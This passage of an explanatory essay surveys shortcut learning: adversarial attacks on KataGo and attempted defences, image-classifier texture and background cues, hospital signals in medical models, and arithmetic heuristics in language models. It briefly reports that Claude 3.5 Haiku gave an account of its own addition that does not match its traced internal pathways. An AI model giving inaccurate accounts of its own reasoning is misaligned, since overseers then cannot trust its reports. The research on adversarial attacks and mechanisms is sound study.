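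The third defence changed the type of network, which was suspected of causing the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so it might have learned a local method of judging groups that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can draw on any other within one layer. At 32,768 visits it played at about the level of top humans. The original attacker, which hadn't been trained against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained attacker won 78% at 65,536. A program can therefore have the weakness without using convolution. The result doesn't refute Wu's idea of double counting, since a transformer might learn a similar flawed procedure.

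A mixture of the two designs has done better on a narrower test. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and trained the network on games between strong human players. On 24 recorded games from the cyclic attacker, the measured probability of a successful attack was 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network. The networks Tseng and colleagues defended also did well against existing attacks but then lost to new ones, so recorded games can't establish that a network is secure.

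KataGo has kept improving. Its training site lists a new and very strong large network in April 2026 and more than 95 million training games. *Transformers are here*, a notice from the game-analysis company AI Sensei, reports that KataGo has also released a transformer-based design that misreads fewer complicated fights. Neither announcement includes a test against cyclic attacks. Earlier networks with each of these advantages fared badly against such attacks, so greater strength and a transformer design are weak reasons to assume that the problem has gone away.

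### Did self-play miss a better solution?

In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence experiments, KataGo's developer attributes the weakness to a lack of relevant games. Fights in which two groups race to capture each other are common in self-play, so the network learns to handle them well. Cyclic groups are rare, and too little of that skill carries over. They also take an enormous number of forms, because the size of the ring, its liberties and the condition of the stones inside can all vary. Each attacker finds one or two forms that work and has little pressure to find more.

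Self-play may even keep these positions rare. Both sides use the same network, so if it overrates the safety of a ring, it also underrates the opponent's chance of attacking that ring successfully. The mistake then seldom leads to a loss. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. They propose training against a more varied set of opponents but did not test whether this would remove the weakness.

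On this account, training missed the ring because learning to judge it correctly would improve the score very little. A network that could do so would predict the results of some self-play games better and win a few more of them, but training could come close to the best possible score without this ability. The cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the same structure, except that the designers chose how rare the exceptions would be, while KataGo's own play determines which positions appear in its training.

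A second weakness follows the same pattern. Tseng and colleagues found a "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. Go's superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. According to KataGo's developer, the superko rule almost never affects the right move, and similar shapes are usually harmless in ordinary games. The network's predictions for these positions don't change when the superko rule does, which suggests that it has learned to ignore the rule there.

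Rarity can't fully explain why networks misjudge rings. After Wu added rings to training, judging them correctly mattered more, but the network still learned particular forms rather than the general idea. We also don't know how much a correct method would help in ordinary play, because nobody has yet shown a network that judges rings reliably and is at least as strong otherwise. The network from the nine rounds of attack and defence lost 66% of its games against the one it started from, with both at 4,096 visits. If learning about rings makes a network less accurate elsewhere, the general solution might not score higher in self-play. But that network had played 18% of its training games against weak and peculiar attackers, which could also explain its loss of strength. It is more likely that the general solution would score higher and training failed to find it, but proving this would take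 a network with both abilities.

### Doesn't every player have weaknesses?

Go has around 10^172 possible positions, too many for any person or program to play them all perfectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play, which means getting better results than people or strong programs, from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position. KataGo's record is evidence only of superhuman play, so it is not surprising that a winning strategy against it exists.

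The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the attackers trained at length against an opponent that never changed, and no one has done this to a human professional. People might have weaknesses that such an attacker would find. But a person who lost a large ring twice in the same way would probably start watching for it, while KataGo's parameters stay fixed between training runs.

KataGo's weakness stands out because a much weaker player could easily correct it. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness. In this test, an all-knowing observer would choose when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program, but wouldn't tell that person what to play. The program fails if the person would consistently and deliberately get a much better result than it would. KataGo fails against the cyclic attack because an amateur could capture the small group inside the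 ring, and would do so almost every time. To a competent player, saving a ring is the same task as saving any other group. KataGo plays well in a very wide range of positions, but its skill at saving groups is narrow because it doesn't extend to rings.

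## What do image classifiers use instead of the object?

An image classifier scores well in training if it labels photographs correctly, and several cues can predict the label. The obvious one is the object's shape, and researchers long assumed that networks recognised objects this way, by combining edges into parts and parts into shapes. An elephant's wrinkled grey skin can also predict the label, as can the background or the hospital in the examples of cows and pneumonia scans described earlier. Unlike a Go program, a classifier has no opponent that might learn to exploit its reliance on such cues.

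Much of the research on these cues uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and ResNet-50, for years a standard convolutional network.

### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks rely on shape or texture by creating pictures in which the two matched different categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce images such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave that picture a 64% probability of showing an Indian elephant.

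The networks also recognised plain silhouettes and outlines much less often than people did. But, as with the invisible opponent in Pong, they could have failed only because the images were unfamiliar. The mixed pictures reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

The main test used 1,280 mixed pictures from 16 categories, made only from objects and textures that all four networks in the study had classified correctly when shown each one separately. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose a category, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture. The "shape bias" is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 22.1% for ResNet-50, and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. This measure excludes answers that matched neither, which both people and networks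 gave in substantial numbers.

ResNet-50 can rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained the same kind of network on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. On ordinary photographs, however, the right label was among its five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) only 82.6% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the standard network. A third network, trained on both sets and then again on ordinary photographs, got 76.7% of ordinary pictures right on its first guess, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. If standard training missed a better solution here, the difference was only about 0.6 percentage points, so this is close to a tied case.

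### Recognising objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how little of a picture a classifier needs. They changed ResNet-50 so that it could process only one small square of the picture at a time. The resulting network, BagNet, scores how strongly each square supports each category and averages the scores. It has no information about how the squares fit together, so a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

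The pictures were 224 pixels wide. BagNet reached a top-5 accuracy of 87.6% with squares 33 pixels wide. With squares 17 pixels wide it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, a well-known 2012 network that uses the whole picture.

Because BagNet adds up the evidence from each square of the image, the researchers could see which squares mattered most. It often identified the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold up their catch for the camera. It recognised book jackets by their lettering, so it confused them with T-shirts that had text on them.

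BagNet shows that small local features are enough to predict most ImageNet labels. Ordinary networks can use the whole picture, so they may work differently, but some older ones seem to work in nearly the same way. Brendel and Bethge scrambled pictures to remove overall shapes while keeping local textures. The accuracy of VGG-16, another widely used network, fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled pictures much harder. Deeper and more accurate networks combined information over longer distances across the picture.

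### Was it really texture?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) has since criticised the mixed pictures. It points out that the texture often brought colour and pieces of outline with it, and also filled the background, which gave the networks more texture than shape to work with. It adds that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) supports the point about backgrounds. It found that erasing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape bias about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

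Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs and 20 human participants, who chose from written category names. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. The table shows accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original photographs.

| Viewer | 9 shuffled pieces | 36 shuffled pieces | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
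|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50's performance dropped most when Burgert and colleagues cut the picture into 36 pieces and shuffled them. They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts, and have no built-in preference for texture. But by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so the smaller drop from smoothing may partly reflect a milder treatment. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which could themselves reduce performance.

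The comparison between the two versions of ResNet-50 is more reliable because they have the same architecture. Modern training, with more varied image alterations and a longer schedule, closed much of the gap between the model and people. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of images, it relied more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images, so the cues it relies on vary with the data as well as the training method.

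Image classifiers can also rely on frequency shortcuts. Any picture can be broken down into patterns that vary slowly across it (low frequencies) and patterns that vary quickly (high frequencies), and a classifier uses a frequency shortcut when it relies heavily on a particular set of these. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) found such shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers trained on ImageNet. The shortcuts still worked well on new test sets that kept the original textures, but hurt performance on artistic and other renditions of the same objects.

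### Larger models and misleading backgrounds

Scale and broader data have made networks rely more on shape. Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a model more than five times the size of the largest comparable one before it. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, they reported that it matched the human balance of shape and texture better than any earlier model.

Vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model, also choose shape more often than older classifiers. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed them the mixed pictures with multiple-choice questions and measured shape biases from 53% to 74%. Much of this preference for shape seems to come from the image network. Many of the models use CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures and has a shape bias of about 60%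 on its own. Adding the language model made a statistically significant difference to shape bias in only four of 11 comparisons, twice towards shape and twice away from it. Changing the wording of the question also moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on accuracy, so both cues were available to it.

These scores come from the disputed mixed pictures and from models that are now old, such as GPT-4V. But CLIP also came closest to people in the tests by Burgert and colleagues, which used a different method. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard image networks trained without language on a small version of ImageNet still mostly followed texture, and that guidance from language shifted them towards shape.

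A model with a better balance of shape and texture can still use the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) measured how much classifiers depend on a suitable background by pasting objects onto backgrounds from their own category and from random categories, then comparing accuracy. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), Bersch, Tran and Roig varied the degree of mismatch. They erased the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, pasted in new ones, and used trained classifiers to rank the new objects by similarity to the original. All 35 models they tested, including CLIP, did worse as the mismatch grew. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the least similar objects than for the most similar.

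Bersch and colleagues also showed six of the models backgrounds with no object. On average, the models named the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 categories. But accuracy fell by only 12 to 16 percentage points when the researchers kept the object and removed the background, so the object provided most of the information.

The effect of backgrounds is harder to measure in natural photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a collection of photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common surroundings and in uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models do significantly worse on the photographs with uncommon surroundings. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap remained after the background was removed, so the animals in those photographs may also be harder to recognise for other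 reasons.

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) looked for misleading associations of any kind in vision-language models. It started with real questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and kept 124 types of error caused by such associations. The best of 15 models answered 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly. This figure is weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes, because the questions came from known failures and the models date from mid-2025 or earlier. Fine-tuning on artificial examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the improvement appeared to carry over to associations that the examples didn't include. Varied examples aimed at the problem therefore helped even though the models had already trained on very large and diverse datasets.

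### Reading the hospital instead of the disease

In medicine, a shortcut can raise a model's test score while making it less useful to doctors. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a pneumonia detector that learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but about 1% of the others.

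AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH images. The network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as networks trained at each site. Its higher score on the combined images apparently came from recognizing which hospital each image came from.

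A separate network identified which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time for NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens helped, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify its source.

To test whether differences in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues trained networks on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each source. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the two sources.

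| Pneumonia rate in training, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on familiar sources, but they scored lower on the Indiana images than they did with balanced data. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. A network that judged only the lungs would have scored lower than these did on the unbalanced data. This case most resembles the mis-scored ones, like the skin-cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks.

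During the pandemic, many developers created an extreme version of the problem by taking COVID-19-positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from new hospitals. When the researchers swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds.

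Testing a model at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at hospitals they haven't trained on. If either is linked to the disease at both the training and test hospitals, a model can use it and still pass the test. In a more extreme example, researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether patients often drank beer. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks reached an AUC of 0.73, although nothing in a knee reliably shows how often someone drinks beer.

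Hospital signals also persist in the large models that researchers train on tissue slides from many medical centres and reuse for different tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined which slides such models represent as similar, and found that cancer type mattered more than medical centre in only one model. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a later comparison of 20 models in which those with more training data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that even in models that usually group images by biology, the medical centre still mattered more than biology for some images.

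Detecting a hospital signal with a probe doesn't prove that a diagnosis depends on it. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that a probe can identify the site of a brain scan even from an untrained network. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment that suppressed the hospital signal in a pathology model. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for identifying the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. That model's diagnosis seems to have depended little on the hospital signal.

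### Patterns that people cannot see

A person can understand why a marker or a background misled a network, but not why an adversarial example did. An adversarial example is a picture with a change too small to notice that makes a network give the wrong label. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether these changes exploit random flaws in the network or real patterns in photographs.

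Here, a feature is any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number. With two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to each picture. A useful feature that is not robust helps with ordinary photographs, but an adversary can cancel or reverse it.

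To test whether networks use such features, the researchers took a picture of a dog, for example, altered it imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". They did this for a whole training set, so the pictures looked mislabelled to any person. They then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

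On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the new network was right 63.3% of the time when the researchers had chosen the false labels at random. A network with normal training reached 95.3%, and random guessing would get 10%. In a harder version, each category always received the same false label, so every dog was labeled "cat". Anything the network learned from the visible dog would lower its test score, yet it was still right 43.7% of the time. The invisible changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs and help to predict their labels.

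Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one network's parameters.

The result makes it less clear what counts as a narrow solution. People see a photograph and its imperceptibly altered copy as the same picture, so a rule that labels them differently is narrow by human standards. But the rule also works on new, unaltered photographs, and the training objective contains nothing about human eyesight. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature".

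Human standards aren't arbitrary, however. A pneumonia detector that relies on signs of which hospital took the X-ray gives worse results for patients elsewhere, however anyone defines the task. The harm from relying on patterns people can't see depends more on how the classifier is used. Someone sorting holiday photographs may never encounter a picture altered to exploit those patterns, but the designer of a security system has to expect one.

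Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple setting in which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training produces one that labels every ordinary example correctly and can fail on altered ones. Training finds the robust classifier only when the objective also penalizes mistakes on altered examples, so the designer has to specify which changes should not affect the label.

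## Do models trained to predict sequences learn rules or collections of heuristics?

Predicting a long sequence seems to allow fewer shortcuts than labelling a photograph. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words, parts of words or numbers), and training adjusts it to predict each token from the ones before it. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of *p*, its error is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. No model can do better on average than one that always gives the true probabilities. The obvious way to calculate those is to simulate the process that produced the sequence, such as arithmetic for a page of sums or the laws of motion for a record of a planet's positions.

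*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares the hope that models trained to predict sequences will learn the underlying rules with the history of astronomy. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, and Newton later found the law of gravity that explains the ellipses and much else. But training error depends only on the predictions, so Kepler's method scores as well as Newton's if it predicts the next position as accurately.

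In natural language inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) reported that models such as BERT often used a shortcut, answering yes when the second sentence merely reused words from the first. Such a model might infer "the doctor paid the actor" from "the doctor was paid by the actor". Later models with more pretraining make this mistake much less often. The models learned the shortcut from a labelled data set in which the answer usually was yes when the sentences shared words, so it is weak evidence about next-token prediction. Arithmetic is a better test, because a general method exists and researchers can look for it inside the model.

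### Arithmetic from many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models do simple arithmetic. It focuses on Llama3-8B, which treats every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the model has to produce the answer to "226 − 68 =" in one step, without writing out digits or carries.

Llama3-8B is a transformer with 32 layers. In each, attention heads copy information between tokens, and neurons then process each position separately. To find which parts matter, the researchers ran the model on one arithmetic problem, replaced one part's activations with those from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the network produced the answer. About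 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers, to particular digits in particular places, or to two equal numbers. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, which gets the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. They call this a bag of heuristics, meaning many partial rules with no single algorithm.

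They tested this by switching neurons off. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others. Accuracy didn't fall further because the remaining heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off neurons from several of the patterns that fitted a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from patterns that didn't fit.

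Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of heuristics. However, the matching neurons gave the correct answer a slightly smaller total boost on the problems it got wrong.

### One sum, two pathways

Anthropic's researchers found a more orderly combination of heuristics in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used the method from *Circuit Tracing*, which trains a more readable network to imitate parts of the model, then traces how one feature, or recognisable pattern of activity, influences the next. When the model adds 36 and 59, two pathways work in parallel.

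The first pathway estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of the two numbers activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates another for a sum near 92. The second pathway handles only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a kind of table entry for 6 + 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

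When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The pathways they traced work differently, so the model's description is poor evidence of what it does internally.

The table entry for 6 + 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises, for example when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the feature there, even though the readable network only approximates the original.

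Other researchers describe a more unified method. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it advances. They propose that the models add by combining positions on this helix, much as one adds hours on a clock face. This need not contradict the heuristics, since a neuron that is active for every number ending in 5 could be responding to a position on such a circle. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic number features found in earlier work as one part of a larger mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a unified account.

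### Did training miss a better method?

Llama3-8B probably failed to learn a method for arithmetic that would have lowered its training error. Most sums in the training text are presumably correct, so a method that always gave the right answer would have had a lower error than one that sometimes failed. On problems with numbers up to 300 and answers that fit in one token, the model got 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right.

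A transformer can learn a general method of addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained one to add numbers with many digits and verified its whole algorithm, including the rare cases. But their model was specialised, so the result doesn't prove that a general language model could have learned such a method under its own objective, while also learning to predict every other kind of text. Nikankin and colleagues note that models which process one digit at a time might work differently from those they studied.

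Training could plausibly fail to find a general method for two reasons. Sums are a small part of ordinary text, so mistakes in them add little to the average error, like the rare levels in the cheese mazes. Each heuristic also lowers the error a little on its own, whereas half of a method for carrying digits may be useless. The training history of Pythia-6.9B fits this explanation. Nikankin and colleagues examined published copies of the model from step 23,000 of training, the earliest that did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. Heuristics already produced most of the correct answers in the earliest copy, and the final set developed gradually. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

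### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues tested the astronomy comparison directly. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation in the true positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets stayed still.

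The researchers then used a method they call an inductive bias probe. It tests how a model learns new tasks, whereas the probes described earlier examine a model's activations. The method starts with a proposed description of the world's state. In Newtonian mechanics, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the sun and planets. The researchers created 100 small data sets whose labels depended only on that state, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and compared the copies' predictions for new inputs. A model that relied on the Newtonian state would make similar predictions for similar states and different predictions for different ones, but the orbit model often did the opposite.

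They also trained the model to predict gravitational force. Newton's law gives the force as *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. After training on the true forces for 1% of the positions in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly.

The researchers next trained the model on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and three of the formulas didn't contain the distance. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). For comparison, the researchers gave a simple method the true state and had it estimate each force from the two most similar known cases. From these estimates, the search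 recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

A search of this kind will return some formula even for erratic predictions, so the strange formulas may not be laws that the model uses. The task was also harder for the model than for the comparison method. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so the positions alone don't determine the force on it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two known force values from every test system in the training data. In the test on our own solar system, they also removed the effect of mass by rescaling each planet's forces so that the largest was always 1, but the predictions were still poor. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that learning to predict orbits did not prepare the model to predict forces, but weaker evidence about what it learned instead.

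In a smaller test, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also predicted most forces poorly after seeing ten correct values per solar system. The prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so the models may have failed because they didn't recognize the task rather than because they couldn't apply the law.

### Othello boards and positions on a line

The same study tested five types of network on two simpler worlds. The first was a lattice task, in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five positions, and can't go past either end. The second was the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing tiles on an 8-by-8 board. The networks received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. Their top prediction was legal every time on the five-position line and more than 99% of the time in Othello.

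The inductive bias probe assigns each position or board a random label of 0 or 1 and trains copies of the network on 100 examples at a time. One score measures how consistently a network makes the same prediction for different move sequences that lead to the same state. The other measures how well it separates different states. Both are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one. On the line, the scores were high with few positions but fell as the number rose. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for consistency and 0.68 for separation.

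In Othello, pretraining on moves did not improve the transformer's scores, but it helped with three other tasks that depend on the board:

| Othello task | Transformer without pretraining | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different predictions for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Which colour has more tiles | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Whether black has more tiles in the top half or the bottom half | 85.5% | 96.5% |
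| Whether black has more tiles along the edge | 96.7% | 99.6% |

The pretrained network had evidently learned a lot about the board. Random labels are a demanding test because they are unrelated to anything that matters in the game, and a network may need to distinguish boards that differ in only a few tiles.

Vafa and colleagues found that the networks were more likely to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained wrong tiles but still allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. This fits the training objective, which scores only the next move. A transformer also has access to the whole list of moves at each step, so it doesn't need to keep a complete board. This access can't be the full explanation, because the recurrent networks in the study showed the same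 pattern, and they have to carry forward whatever they will need later.

### What made the difference between Kepler and Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure with orbits to three missing inductive biases in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). The first is spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token starts as a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins start out no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

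It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues tested the published orbit model with a linear probe and could recover the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. A circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters, which is a poor basis for calculating distances. In smaller experiments on simple waves, they found that the shortfall from a perfect map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × *D*^(−1.15) × *V*^(1.33),

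where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

That creates a problem with stability, which is the second missing bias. The network predicts a long path by using each predicted position as input for the next, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this drift by forcing every prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added moderate random noise to the input positions during training, so that the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. Ordinary coordinates then gave better predictions than bins at every amount of training data the researchers tried.

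The network still didn't learn Newton's law until the researchers added the third bias, temporal locality, by limiting how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the dimensions and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but recovered the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probe recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well (about 0.9).

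A short context favours the force because of how Newton's law determines the next position. If *r*(*t*) is the planet's position at time *t* and Δ*t* is the time between observations, then approximately

*r*(*t* + Δ*t*) = 2*r*(*t*) − *r*(*t* − Δ*t*) + *a*(*t*)Δ*t*².

The first two terms continue the last movement in a straight line. The third bends the path according to the acceleration *a*(*t*), the force per unit of the planet's mass. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the acceleration there is also 1, and that Δ*t* is 0.2. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position on the circle.

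A network given two positions can make this calculation easily, but working out the whole ellipse from them is more complicated. A network given 100 positions can fit a curve to the path and continue it. The fit also averages out the noise in individual positions, whereas noise in either of two positions directly distorts the estimated movement. The networks with longer contexts predicted more accurately.

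That result changes how to classify the original failure. For predicting orbits around a single sun, fitting an ellipse worked at least as well as Newton's law, and slightly better under these conditions, so training did not miss a higher-scoring solution. The ellipse fit is a general solution if the task is to continue such orbits, but a narrow one if the task is mechanics, because it doesn't provide the force law needed for other problems.

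The corrected experiment was also simpler than the original. Liu and colleagues used one planet, one time interval and a sun whose mass never changed, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. They showed that the force was present in the network's activations but didn't test whether the network could apply it to new tasks, an ability Vafa and colleagues had found lacking.

### Can a collection of heuristics be a general ability?

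A model that uses many heuristics can still have general ability, because heuristics can combine to give exact answers. In the sum 36 + 59, the last digit and a rough estimate determine the answer as long as the estimate is off by less than 5. A larger collection of heuristics can also cover more cases. Llama3-70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, got 99% of multiplications right, compared with 84% for the smaller model. Nikankin and colleagues found the same kinds of heuristics in the larger model. Its accuracy on division was lower, at 73%, so greater size did not help everywhere.

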